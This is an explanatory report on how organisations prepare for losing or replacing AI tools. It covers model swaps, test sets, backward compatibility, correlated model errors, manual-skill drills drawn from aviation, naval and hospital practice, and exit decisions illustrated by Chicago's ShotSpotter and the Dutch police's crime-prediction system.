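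*When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models on the same benchmark, so published scores are a poor guide to which model will run an office's agents best.

Changing models in the middle of a job adds another problem, because the new model reads the old one's record of the work and tends to copy its habits. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, tested this on shopping, travel planning and web research. When a larger model took over from a smaller one, it completed 23.7% of the remaining tasks if it received the full record and 29.9% if it received a summary. When the smaller model took over from the larger, it completed 28.6% with the full record and 14.7% with a summary. An office can avoid choosing between the two by changing models between jobs. If it can't wait, a summary is safer when the old model was the weaker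 one.

### A test set of past cases

An organisation can best judge a new model on its own past cases, where it knows the right answer. Suppose the insurer's tool recommends one of four decisions on each claim: pay in full, pay in part, reject or investigate. If two experienced people each spend ten minutes on each of 500 old claims to agree on the right decision, building the test set takes about 167 hours of work. Someone also has to add new cases as policies and laws change.

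The average score isn't enough to judge a replacement model. For *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 questions to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average on an instruction-following test rose by 1.9 percentage points, but the new model did reliably worse on 8.3% of the prompts. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the average on that test fell by 3.9 points under strict marking, but hardly at all when the marking ignored small formatting errors. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models' answers often varied, so an office with easier work would probably see less change. It should still run each case several times and keep the results for each one.

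Automatic marking saves time but needs checking. Verint compared several automatic graders with human judgement on the kind of documents it works with, and even the best grader accepted an estimated 37.5% of wrong answers. The company then adjusted its comparisons for these errors. An office can do the same if people mark a sample by hand.

A test set built from past cases can't include a kind of claim that nobody has made yet. Tursio built a set of 110 questions from its customers' real queries and still couldn't cover enough queries that combine several tables. A test set also measures only the model, while in daily work a person checks the model's output.

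### When people watch for the old mistakes

Operators learn by trial and error which of a model's answers need checking. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher, told Scientific American in comments on the Pentagon's removal of Claude that people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. She expected a slightly higher risk of automation bias at first, especially among the power users who knew Claude's weaknesses best.

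An experiment in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) supports her. Online workers sorted objects with an AI adviser that was right 80% of the time. They earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one, so they had to learn when to trust it. Halfway through, the researchers raised the adviser's accuracy to 85%. Workers whose new adviser made errors where the old one hadn't did worse than they would have with the old one, until they learned the new pattern. The task was an artificial game, and professionals who understand their subject might notice new errors sooner.

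Suppose the insurer tests its present model and a replacement on the 500 claims, and both score 90%.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 415 | 35 | 450 |
| Old model wrong | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Total | 450 | 50 | 500 |

Each model makes 50 errors, but only 15 are common to both. The new model's other 35 errors fall on claims that the old one got right, where staff have learned to check less carefully. If staff catch 80% of errors where they expect them and 30% elsewhere, they miss 10 of the old model's 50 errors. With the new model, they miss 3 of the 15 familiar errors and about 25 of the 35 unfamiliar ones, or about 28 in total. Nearly three times as many wrong decisions reach customers, although the two models have the same score.

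To do no worse than the old model at first, the new one could make only about 18 errors, so it would have to be right more than 96% of the time. The percentages of errors caught are guesses, and the calculation probably overstates the problem. People learn to distrust certain kinds of claims, such as water damage, so they may already be looking closely at some of the 35. Some people also check an unfamiliar tool more carefully than one they know.

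Bansal and colleagues' compatibility score is the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right. Here it is 415/450, or 92%. The insurer can report it alongside accuracy and, before the switch, show staff the 35 claims that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, so they don't discover the new errors while handling real customers' claims.

### A second model in regular use

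The insurer can shorten the relearning by having staff use the second model regularly. It might send that model 5% of claims all year, or every claim on one day a month. Staff would also discover an expired password or a retired backup model before an emergency.

Keeping a replacement model ready mainly requires another contract, another security review and time to keep two sets of prompts working. Sometimes one backup isn't enough. Verint ruled out many models over bias, licences, or where customers' data would be held. None of the remaining models could both cover all its regions and process files, so the company chose two.

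Light use of the second model won't show whether its supplier could handle all the insurer's claims on a busy day, or whether staff would catch rare errors. If the model handled 5% of claims, staff would see a twentieth of the mistakes they would see if it handled them all.

### Running both models, and a way back

In parallel running, both models process the same live claims for some weeks. Staff act only on the old model's answers and then examine the claims where the two models disagree. If live claims resemble the test set, the models will disagree on the 70 out of every 500 where exactly one is wrong, and on some of the 15 where both are wrong. If they give the same wrong answer on nine of those 15, staff have 76 claims to examine. At ten minutes each, this takes about 13 hours and finds 41 of the new model's 50 errors, missing the nine where both models give the same wrong answer.

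The insurer also pays for both models during the trial. Comparing them takes longer when the output is free text, because two good summaries rarely use the same words. Agents are even harder to run in parallel, since only one can pay a claim. The other must run with its actions blocked, so the trial never tests what it would do after a payment fails.

To be able to switch back, the insurer has to keep the old model, its prompts and its connections ready until the new model has been shown to work. It should decide beforehand which results would make it switch back, such as customers successfully appealing twice as many decisions as before. Amazon's system applies a similar rule to prompts, keeping the last good version if a new one scores too far below it. Switching back doesn't undo the new model's decisions, so someone has to find those claims in the logs and check them. If the supplier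 has retired the old model or a government has banned it, the insurer needs a third model or a manual method.

### What several suppliers can't protect against

A second supplier protects the insurer if the first one fails, raises its price or changes its terms. It also improves the insurer's bargaining position, because the insurer can credibly threaten to leave. The Pentagon gained similar protection when it approved several companies' models for classified work.

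But different suppliers' models often make the same mistakes. In the insurer's test, the models' errors overlapped on 15 claims, when about five would have overlapped if the errors had been unrelated. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. This agreement was higher among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A buyer who picks the two best models may therefore get less variety than one who picks a good model and an average one.

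Taking a vote among models doesn't solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model gave the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often went to a wrong answer that several models shared.

Suppliers can also fail together when they rely on the same network or cloud. If two suppliers are each down 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, each is down for about 88 hours a year, but both are down at once for less than one hour. The Cloudflare outage of November 2025, which reportedly disrupted both Claude and ChatGPT, lasted about five and a half hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). That is longer than the two suppliers in the example would be down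 together by chance over six years.

Outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok began within about half an hour of one another on 3 September 2026. OpenAI blamed a routing error, and SpaceX attributed Grok's failure to a computing centre in Memphis, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. The suppliers identified no common cause, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, so the timing may have been a coincidence. Cursor, a coding tool that uses several suppliers' models, also had problems, which it blamed on the Grok and Claude outages. Gemini had only limited trouble, so customers who kept it as a backup could probably have kept working. Running an open-weight model on its own computers would protect the insurer better against a network failure, but the insurer would have to buy and maintain the machines.

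Having more suppliers doesn't help if the insurer has to stop using AI for a task. A court might bar insurers from rejecting claims on a language model's advice, or the insurer might find that every model it has tested undervalues the same kind of injury.

### Whether a replacement is enough

For most work, a second model is probably all the preparation an organisation needs. Organisations usually lose a model because its supplier retires it, or because of a dispute or ban that affects only that supplier, and another model solves all of these problems. Only 8% of the moves in Kim's sample were to a different supplier. Outages that affect several suppliers have lasted hours, and most office work can wait that long. A second model also works at full speed from the first day, while people working by hand may be slower.

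The argument fails for work that can't wait out an outage and for work in which a mistake common to all models could seriously hurt someone. The insurer can check its inventory for both kinds of work. A replacement model is enough for 36 of its 40 workflows if those 36 could stop for a day without much harm, and if the insurer could drop them or hire temporary staff when it had to give up AI. The other four also need people who can still do the work.

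## Keeping people in practice and rehearsing without the tool

For four of its 40 workflows, the insurer needs people who can decide claims by hand at short notice. Its staff can probably do this in the year it buys an AI tool. To maintain that ability, the insurer has to choose what they practise and how often, and check whether the practice works. Airlines, navies and hospitals faced the same choices long before offices had language models.

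### What pilots forget

In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them from flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls well, but they were significantly worse at remembering procedures, calculating in their heads and picturing where the aircraft was. US rules make a similar distinction. A pilot without passengers may still fly by looking outside after almost two years without flying, but may not fly on instruments after more than six months of inactivity.

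Airline pilots fly all the time, but computers now do much of the work. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and took the automation away piece by piece. The pilots had almost 18,000 flying hours each on average. Their steering was mostly sound, although their control of speed slipped in the busy minutes after an abandoned landing. Navigating without the flight computer went much worse:

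| Task without the flight computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Reach a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Recognise the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the lowest permitted altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

Only one of the 16 pilots completed the exercise without a navigation error. The pilots could still work the old radio equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. All of them had practised this kind of navigation in their original training, but none still did.

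The researchers also secretly switched off the system that warns of instrument failures, then introduced three faults. Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but about a third didn't check a faulty altimeter or heading indicator against the others in the cockpit. When the airspeed readings were false, 15 of the 16 flew on until the stall warning went off. The seven pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling faults in their airline's training did no better than the rest. The researchers suspect that such training covers only a few familiar failures.

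The researchers had no earlier results to compare with, so the experiment can't show how much these 16 pilots' skills had declined. Handling skills may fade too. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a hand-flown approach and found that accuracy differed significantly between groups with different amounts of practice and training. Still, both the 1971 study and the 747 experiment suggest that thinking skills fade sooner than handling skills.

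The 747 pilots show how practice can miss the skills that fade. Eleven of them sometimes switched off the autopilot to stay sharp, but only two also switched off the flight director, a display that shows the pilot where to steer. The other nine practised the hand movements while a computer decided on the course. An analyst who rewrites a model's summary in her own words is doing much the same. To practise the skill that fades, she has to start from the raw reports.

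### Encouragement or quotas

The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), a safety alert from the US aviation regulator, encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions permit, occasionally for whole departures and arrivals. The captain decides when, after considering factors such as weather, traffic and the crew's experience. The alert advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

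The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) repeats this advice and warns that pilots know many of the required hand-flown exercises so well that test results may not reflect their real skill. It therefore recommends adding unexpected exercises, such as a visual approach from 20 miles out with no flight director, automatic thrust or help from air traffic control. The guidance isn't binding, but US airlines must include some manual exercises in their training, such as recovering from a stall.

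The objection to quotas is reasonable, because ten hours of easy flying may teach a pilot nothing. But when practice is left to people's discretion, busy people put it off, because it takes time now and may never be needed. An office can set a minimum as a first guess and change it when test results show that people need more or less practice.

### Steering by the stars

The US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation, the method of finding a ship's position from the sun and stars, in 2006. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015) reports that the Academy started again in 2015 because satellite navigation can fail through jamming, cyberattack or an ordinary electrical fault. The new teaching took up three hours of a course for third-year students. That can show future officers that the method exists, but a ship also needs someone who can use it. HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students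 again learn to sail by the stars* reports that the fleet had already restored lessons for navigators and their assistants in 2011. Officers at the Navy's surface warfare school got 26 hours of classes and sextant practice, according to Ocean Navigator.

During a deployment in 2021 and 2022, the amphibious assault ship USS Essex practiced navigating without GPS on a real voyage. According to the U.S. Navy's *Stars Guide Essex Home*, the ship sailed more than 1,800 nautical miles from Hawaii to the San Diego area in six days, and its navigation team used only sextants, paper charts and hand calculations. A second team in another room silently tracked the ship by GPS, with orders to step in if it strayed ten miles off course. It was two miles off on average and never more than five.

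The voyage is a good model for a live rehearsal because the captain decided in advance how large an error she would accept, and the people rehearsing couldn't see the ship's true position. But the crew had practised on two earlier ocean crossings, and a celestial navigation instructor had come aboard to help, so the voyage is weak evidence of what an average ship could do.

The Navy now requires ships to practise celestial navigation when they cross open ocean, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet* (2026). The Navy's course for navigators grew from five weeks in 2025 to seven, and it teaches paper methods before electronic ones.

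### Hospital drills

Hospitals regularly lose access to their electronic patient records. ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025), a US government guide for hospitals, warns that many organisations probably have employees who don't know how to work on paper. It recommends training and testing staff, keeping paper forms ready and holding at least one unannounced drill a year.

In *Implications of electronic health record downtime*, Larsen, Fong and colleagues (2017) searched 80,381 reports of safety problems and found 76 that explicitly described an event during a records system outage. In 46% of those, the hospital had no outage procedure or staff didn't follow it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *5 study insights into patient safety events when EHRs go down*. People file these reports when something goes wrong, so the figure doesn't show how often procedures fail overall. The researchers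 also said that few organisations practise their procedures, according to Healthcare IT News' *Patient safety jeopardized by EHR downtime, JAMIA says*.

Drills are rare partly because a hospital can't close for an afternoon. *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train without closing. In July 2024, 60 employees of a South Korean hospital worked in a computer room, using emergency software in place of the normal records, and took all seven simulated outpatients from registration to payment. The researchers report that the exercise took about 80 hours of staff time, compared with about 150 for the previous year's conventional training.

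The drill showed that sixty people could use the procedure to handle seven patients, but not that they could keep up with a normal morning at a hospital that has about 3,500 outpatient visits a day. The staff had also attended training sessions beforehand, and the simulated failure did not affect the network or internal messaging.

Better evidence that rehearsing helps comes from *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies*, in which four Swiss hospital pharmacies each went through two simulated disasters at least four months apart. They completed 69% of the expected actions the first time and 84% the second, and the time needed to gather a crisis team fell from 23 minutes to 5. The study had no comparison group that skipped the first exercise, but that exercise led three of the four pharmacies to write a disaster plan.

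### A year with AI in cancer treatment

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) followed 42 doctors, physicists, treatment planners and administrators for a year after their hospital system introduced an AI tool for planning radiation treatment. Planning became 15% faster. By the ninth month, at least three planners said they had become slower or less skilled at making a plan by hand. In a workshop, the researchers asked "a couple" of planners to make one from scratch. They finished, but took longer than they used to.

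The researchers called this exercise informal and published no times, so it is only weak evidence. It is consistent with what the planners said about themselves, and it took so little effort that any department could repeat it and record the times.

Some staff found their own ways to keep in practice. One person made at least one plan a week without AI. Another outlined organs and tumours by hand once a week, and recorded this as quality assurance so that it would look legitimate on paper. A physicist had colleagues predict the tool's output before running it, and whoever came closest won a coffee. This game requires almost nothing and makes people think before they see the answer. But only a minority practised in these ways, and when one participant argued for regular manual practice, an administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." The researchers didn't test whether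 those who practised kept their skills better than the others.

In later workshops, other clinicians proposed monthly planning drills without AI. A group of software developers, user-experience researchers and engineering managers proposed monthly coding drills, such as rewriting a tax rule from scratch. Both proposals were for imagined workplaces, and nobody has reported results from trying them.

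### Which tasks and which people

The insurer doesn't need to practise everything in its four workflows. Suppose one of them handles urgent injury claims, where someone reads the medical report, checks it against the policy, sets a payment and writes to the customer. A template can replace the model's letter, so nobody needs to practise writing it. Practice is most useful for reading the report and setting the payment, because those steps require judgement that staff also need every day to catch the tool's mistakes.

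More than a few enthusiasts need to keep in practice, because some of them may be off shift or on holiday when the tool fails. Suppose an intelligence cell of ten analysts needs three who can work by hand whenever the tool fails, and each analyst is available 60% of the time. If four keep in practice, the chance that at least three of them are available is only 48%. If eight do, it is 95%. A careful roster could achieve the same with fewer people, but someone would have to maintain it. CRICO's *EHR Downtime*, advice for American clinicians, says that everyone should take part in a drill and that drills should cover different times and places.

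### How often, and what it costs

Suppose a case takes an analyst one hour with the tool and five without it. If all ten analysts do one live case by hand every week, their four extra hours each add up to 40 of the cell's 400 weekly hours, or 10%, which is a lot to ask of a busy office. One case each every four weeks would take 2.5%.

Research on forgetting gives only a rough idea of which to choose. The pilots in the 1971 study had lost much of their mental skill after four months, so a longer gap looks risky for work that consists of judgement. But the researchers kept those pilots from flying at all, while analysts who use a model still think about their subject every day. A 2011 study in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia*, which Casner and colleagues cite, also reported that complex procedural skills lasted longer, for at least a year after one simulation session.

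One case every four weeks is therefore a sensible start. The cell could add a full day without the tool every three months, which would use at most 80 of 5,200 hours, or about 1.5%. To find a better interval, it could then have half the analysts practise every four weeks and half every twelve, and test everyone after six months. If both halves do equally well, the whole cell can probably practise less often. With five people in each half, only a large difference would show, so the cell should repeat the test before relying on the longer gap.

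### Live cases, past cases and a pass mark

Practising on live cases takes less extra time because the work needs doing anyway. If the analysts used old cases instead, all five hours would be extra, and weekly practice would take up 12.5% of their working time instead of 10%. But old cases have known answers, mistakes on them can't hurt anyone, and the supervisor can choose how difficult they are. An office can use live cases for routine practice and old ones for rare or dangerous situations.

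The insurer can protect live cases the way the Essex did. A claims handler decides without seeing the tool's answer, and a colleague compares the two decisions before any money goes out. If the proposed payments differ by more than 10%, a third person looks at the claim. This also catches some of the tool's mistakes, since the handler will sometimes be right when the two disagree.

Before a rehearsal, the insurer has to decide what counts as a pass. Suppose 60 urgent injury claims arrive over three days, the longest these customers can wait, and three handlers have 72 working hours between them in that time. If a claim takes 45 minutes by hand, they need 45 hours and finish in time. If they are out of practice and take 75 minutes, they need 75 hours and fail, even if every decision is right. To pass, they might have to decide all 60 claims by the end of the third day, with no more than three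 wrong decisions and none that leaves an injured person unable to pay for treatment.

A failed rehearsal is useful only if something changes afterwards. The insurer can train more handlers, simplify the form or decide which claims to process first, and then repeat the exercise within a few months, as the Swiss pharmacies did.

### How rehearsals mislead

People who know the date of a drill can clear their desks, look up the procedure and ask their best colleague to be there. An unannounced drill shows how people manage without the tool on an ordinary day. The manager and a few people who can stop the drill still need to know about it beforehand, so that nobody gets hurt.

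A rehearsal without the tool can overstate a team's capacity if only its veterans take part. Suppose four experienced analysts can each summarise 40 reports a day by hand and their six newer colleagues can each do 20. If only the four take part, their supervisor may conclude that all ten can handle 400 reports a day, when they can handle 280. Choosing participants at random from the roster avoids this.

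A rehearsal can be too easy if the supervisor picks tidy, typical cases, which people are least likely to get wrong. It can also be too easy if the tool simply disappears, because everyone knows at once that they have to take over. Bae and colleagues cite an exercise at a German hospital that simulated attackers manipulating patient monitors. Only about 60% of the 20 intensive care nurses noticed a problem with the equipment. Some rehearsals should therefore begin with the tool running but giving wrong answers.

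Managers cancel rehearsals when work is heavy, which is understandable and sometimes right. But a team that can't work without its tool for one afternoon in a busy month couldn't cope with a real failure that month either. The manager should write down the reason for cancelling, tell whoever is responsible for the exit plan, and set a new date. After two cancellations in a row, the office should stop relying on its manual method until it has tested that method.

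### People who never had the skill

Practice schedules are meant to maintain skills that people already have. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings on pilots may not hold if airlines reduce initial training in manual flying. In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) distinguish losing a skill from never acquiring it, and from acquiring a flawed version that looks like the real thing. Their paper is a theory of medical training, and they haven't tested its proposals. But they cite an experiment in which medical students given misleading AI explanations made less accurate diagnoses than students given no explanation. With the misleading explanations, students' confidence also stopped matching how often they were right.

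In the radiation study, experienced staff seemed to know when to distrust the tool, while some newer colleagues felt safe using it even for complex cases. Giving newcomers a manual case once a month won't fix this, because they first need to learn the work with someone correcting them.

A new analyst might summarise 200 reports by hand before using the model. At 20 minutes each, this takes about 67 hours, and checking them at five minutes each takes an experienced colleague another 17. That is roughly two working weeks for each newcomer, less than many professions spend on training. After that, the newcomer can use the model but write down a conclusion first in some cases, so that the supervisor can see whether the newcomer's conclusions increasingly differ from the model's.

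The Navy's navigation instructors teach paper methods first for a similar reason. They argue that students who understand the calculation can tell when a screen looks wrong. Pass rates among enlisted sailors rose by 17% after the Navy expanded the course, but the course also got two weeks longer, so teaching paper methods first may not have contributed to the improvement.

Organisations also need to teach the work while they still have experienced people who can teach it. One that waits until those people have left may have to piece the work together from old files, as the accounting firm did after it gave up its software.

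### When unaided work is worse for the patient

If an AI tool improves a doctor's work, switching it off for practice may harm a patient who gets nothing in return. The benefit to future patients doesn't fully answer this serious objection. Hospitals accept a similar trade-off when junior doctors learn on real patients, but they require those doctors to be supervised.

Practising without the tool on past cases avoids the risk of harming someone, so it should be the default wherever a mistake on a live case would be serious and nobody could correct it in time. In many other tasks, the work can be checked before anyone acts on it. For example, a doctor can read a scan or draft a treatment plan alone and then compare it with the tool's version, so the patient still benefits from the tool.

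Organizations can also compare the mistakes that practice without the tool causes with those it would prevent if the tool were lost. Suppose a clinic reads 10,000 scans a year. Doctors make mistakes on 4% of scans with the tool, on 6% without it if they are in practice, and on 15% without it if they are not. Reading 500 scans a year without the tool would cause ten extra mistakes. If the clinic then lost the tool, being in practice would prevent nine mistakes in every 100 scans, which would offset the ten extra mistakes after about 111 scans, or four days. If checking the practice readings against the tool's caught eight of the ten extra mistakes, offsetting the rest would take less than a day.

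These percentages are guesses. A clinic that expects to lose its tool for only an hour or two a year might reasonably practise on past cases alone. If even well-practised doctors did far worse than the tool, the clinic might do better to postpone scans during an outage or keep a second tool ready. Its doctors would still need enough practice to notice when either tool is wrong.

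## Deciding to stop and carrying it out

An organisation can have an exit plan, a second model and staff who still work well by hand, yet keep using a bad tool for years because nobody decides to stop. Researchers have studied how that decision comes about, mostly in cases involving older software that scores people or places.

### What makes organisations stop

In *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab collected 61 cases in which automated systems for public services in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had been paused or cancelled. They asked experts for examples and searched news reports and government documents, then studied 12 cases closely and interviewed 23 people. Thirty-one systems ended after going into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums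 that came before any known use, many of them on facial recognition.

| What contributed to the decision | Cases, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| The government's own doubts that the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical press coverage | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| The government's own concerns about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| A critical review by a government body | 12 |
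| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |

Including two smaller categories, the researchers counted 147 factors, about 2.4 per case. The most common was doubt about whether the system worked, which is encouraging because an organisation can investigate that without waiting for a scandal. But outsiders often had to push for a system to be stopped. Of the 31 systems already in use, 17 had attracted critical press coverage, and government reviews or legal challenges helped to end 18. Australia ran robodebt, an automated system for recovering welfare debts, for almost four years, although reviewers, reporters and lawyers had made it clear that it was demanding money people didn't owe.

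*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 algorithms that critics wanted to end because of harm they did or might do. Owners had abandoned 24 of them, mostly by choice. Courts could force an owner to stop, but this took years. The lawyers who challenged Idaho's way of setting home-care budgets spent 2,000 hours on the case and over $40,000 on experts. Free-standing products such as chatbots were much easier to give up than systems that other work depended on.

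Oregon's Department of Human Services had spent four years piloting a tool that predicted which children were at risk of maltreatment, to help staff screen calls. In 2022 the Associated Press published a critical story, and Senator Ron Wyden immediately asked the department about racial bias. Two weeks after the story, the department decided to end the pilot, according to Johnson and colleagues. Four years was a long time to go without deciding whether the pilot had succeeded. The department may already have had doubts, but the timing suggests that outside pressure was decisive.

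Both research teams relied mainly on public sources, so their figures can't show how often organisations stop using such tools. The figures probably overstate the role of the press, because a manager who drops a tool that hardly anyone uses doesn't make the news. Johnson and colleagues also caution that their account may not fit recent generative AI.

### Chicago's gunshot sensors

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones used to detect gunfire. Software picks out likely shots and calculates where they came from. An employee of the supplier, now called SoundThinking, then listens to the recording before the police get an alert. Chicago signed a three-year, $33 million contract in 2018. The police asked for an extension in November 2020, nine months before the contract was due to end, and the city granted it a month later.

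Chicago's Office of Inspector General published figures on the results only after that. Its report, *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), covers 50,176 alerts over 17 months, or about 97 a day. Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1%. They recorded no outcome for 8,346 alerts, and excluding those raises the share to 10.9%. Either figure would be easier to interpret alongside the same share for emergency calls about gunfire.

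The tool's defenders reasonably answered that most gunfire goes unreported. The inspector general cites research from Washington, DC, in which only about one in eight shooting incidents led to a 911 call. Chicago's police superintendent, Larry Snelling, supported the system, and 13 council members wrote to him that it was "critical to locating victims", according to WBEZ's *Mayor Johnson to end ShotSpotter deal after summer* (2024).

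Mayor Brandon Johnson had promised during his campaign to end the contract. On 13 February 2024 the City of Chicago (2024) announced that it would switch the system off on 22 September, and that the police would use the months before then to train staff and develop new ways of responding to gun violence. The council passed an ordinance to keep the system, but the mayor considered the ordinance unenforceable, and the city switched the system off on the planned date.

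Other preparations came late. The City of Chicago (2024) asked companies for ideas about new technology only as the old system was ending. The day after the switch-off, the deputy mayor for community safety could not yet tell South Side Weekly what a planned 60-day transition would involve. He argued, reasonably, that the police could cope, since several districts had never had the sensors and seemed to manage without them.

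### What the sensors did, and what nobody can now tell

Eric Piza, a Northeastern University criminologist, studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City. He found no reduction in gun crime and no increase in convictions, but police responded faster and did better at locating victims and recovering evidence, according to the Chicago Justice Project's *What does the science say about ShotSpotter?* (2024). The amount of time saved is disputed. Chicago police reported a gain of more than two minutes, based on arrival times officers logged themselves. A 2023 Northeastern study used GPS data from patrol cars and found a gain of about ten seconds, South Side Weekly reported.

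Answering 97 alerts a day also takes officers away from other calls. In *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, Topper and Ferrazares (2024) measured this using ShotSpotter's gradual spread across Chicago's police districts. With ShotSpotter, dispatchers took 23% longer to send officers to 911 calls, and officers arrived 13% later. These figures come from the 2024 draft of the study, which has since appeared in a journal.

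If that is right, police should have responded faster to other calls once the sensors were off. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* compares the first nine months of 2024 with the same months of 2025. Response times for the most urgent calls, excluding gunshots, fell by 2.36 minutes in areas that had lost the sensors and by 1.10 minutes elsewhere. The difference, about a minute and a quarter, is a rough estimate of the effect of the switch-off. SoundThinking objected in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* that a before-and-after comparison can't establish cause, and that this one left out the tool's main purpose, getting help to shootings that nobody reports. The company has an obvious interest, but both objections are correct.

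An alderman told reporters that the University of Chicago Crime Lab estimated ShotSpotter had saved 85 lives a year, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*. Homicides fell by 32.1% between the two nine-month periods in the areas that lost the sensors, but this doesn't disprove the estimate because they might have fallen further with the sensors on. The Crime Lab wasn't fully independent, since it had helped the police set up the analysis centres that handled the alerts.

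On this evidence, ShotSpotter probably helped officers find some victims and probably delayed help for other people. Nobody can say which effect was larger. According to WTTW News' *CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides* (2026), researchers couldn't compare response times for gunshots because police records didn't always distinguish the system's alerts from 911 calls. The city also doesn't own the data that SoundThinking collected, as council members discussed at a hearing covered in CBS News' *Johnson administration tells Chicago City Council finding ShotSpotter replacement could take*. Chicago could have tried to secure that data in the seven months between its announcement and the switch-off.

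In a non-binding referendum in November 2026, more than 72% of Chicago voters supported restarting gunshot detection. Two weeks later the council voted 43 to 7 to demand a new contract within 30 days, according to CBS News' *Chicago City Council seeks to force Mayor Brandon Johnson's hand*. The mayor wants a trial first, and after the referendum officials widened the planned trial to all the companies on their shortlist, including SoundThinking, according to CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*. Many people want the technology, which is a legitimate reason to reconsider, but the votes aren't evidence of whether it saves lives.

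### The Dutch police end their crime predictions

The Dutch police gave up their Crime Anticipation System with much less publicity. Intelligence officers had to sort and supplement the system's predictions before patrols could use them. The official entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, updated in December 2025, states that the police decided after an evaluation to phase the system out from 1 December. In February 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that they had dropped it quietly, which led to questions in the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of parliament.

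Asked whether the system had ever had clear goals and measurable criteria for success, the justice minister, Van Weel (2026), replied in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel ‘Politie stapte in stilte af van algoritme’* that the results of prevention are hard to measure. He said the system had helped several police teams, but acknowledged that its exact operational value had been unclear. About 18 months earlier, the police had begun checking their algorithms against stricter legal, technical and ethical standards. The system no longer met them, and the police concluded that fixing it would take more effort than it was worth.

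As early as May 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reported that the system had no check for bias, and called the police's response to its findings particularly worrying. The police used the system for another three and a half years. Van Weel said the police had changed the algorithm several times, partly because of such concerns, and had received no sign of actual discrimination. But a lack of complaints is weak evidence against bias if nobody checks for it.

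The police's reason for stopping was sensible, but they could have given much the same reason in 2022. By 2025 they had a standard for judging the system and a process for applying that standard to older algorithms as well as new ones.

### Triggers

The main advantage of setting triggers in advance, as in the insurer's exit plan, is that people agree on them before they have a result to defend. If the insurer checks 200 of its AI tool's decisions every month and 10% are normally wrong, it can expect about 20 errors and could set the trigger at 30. If the true error rate stayed at 10%, chance alone would produce 30 or more errors in fewer than 2% of months. If it doubled to 20%, the first monthly check would almost certainly set off the trigger.

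Even so, the insurer would have about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so it shouldn't drop the tool automatically after a single bad month. It can instead require a named person to decide within a week whether to keep the tool, and to write down the reason if it stays. Chicago's council tried something similar when it required a contract or a written explanation. Such a rule works only if somebody reads the explanation and can reject it.

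Numerical thresholds miss some problems, so a legal ruling, a serious injury, or an auditor's finding left unanswered for three months can also serve as a trigger. A fixed date for the decision is useful too, because some tools never fail badly enough to force one. A trigger has failed if managers raise the threshold each time the tool reaches it, or if a pilot gets a third extension.

### Who decides

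The person who decides shouldn't be one of the tool's users or the person who bought it. The Chicago police used ShotSpotter every day, and in 2020 they asked for the contract to be extended and got the extension before the inspector general had analysed the results. A later mayor didn't use the tool, but he had campaigned on ending the contract. A better choice would be someone who hasn't committed to either outcome, such as a senior manager from another department who has the budget and authority to act.

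An outsider can misjudge how much the work depends on the tool, so the users should present their evidence and the results of their last rehearsal without it. Any operator who sees a tool doing harm should be able to pause it immediately, for a day, without asking permission, but only the independent person should be able to end its use or turn it back on. If operators never pause the tool, it may be working well, or they may expect to get in trouble for pausing it. A supervisor can find out which by asking operators when they last wanted to pause it.

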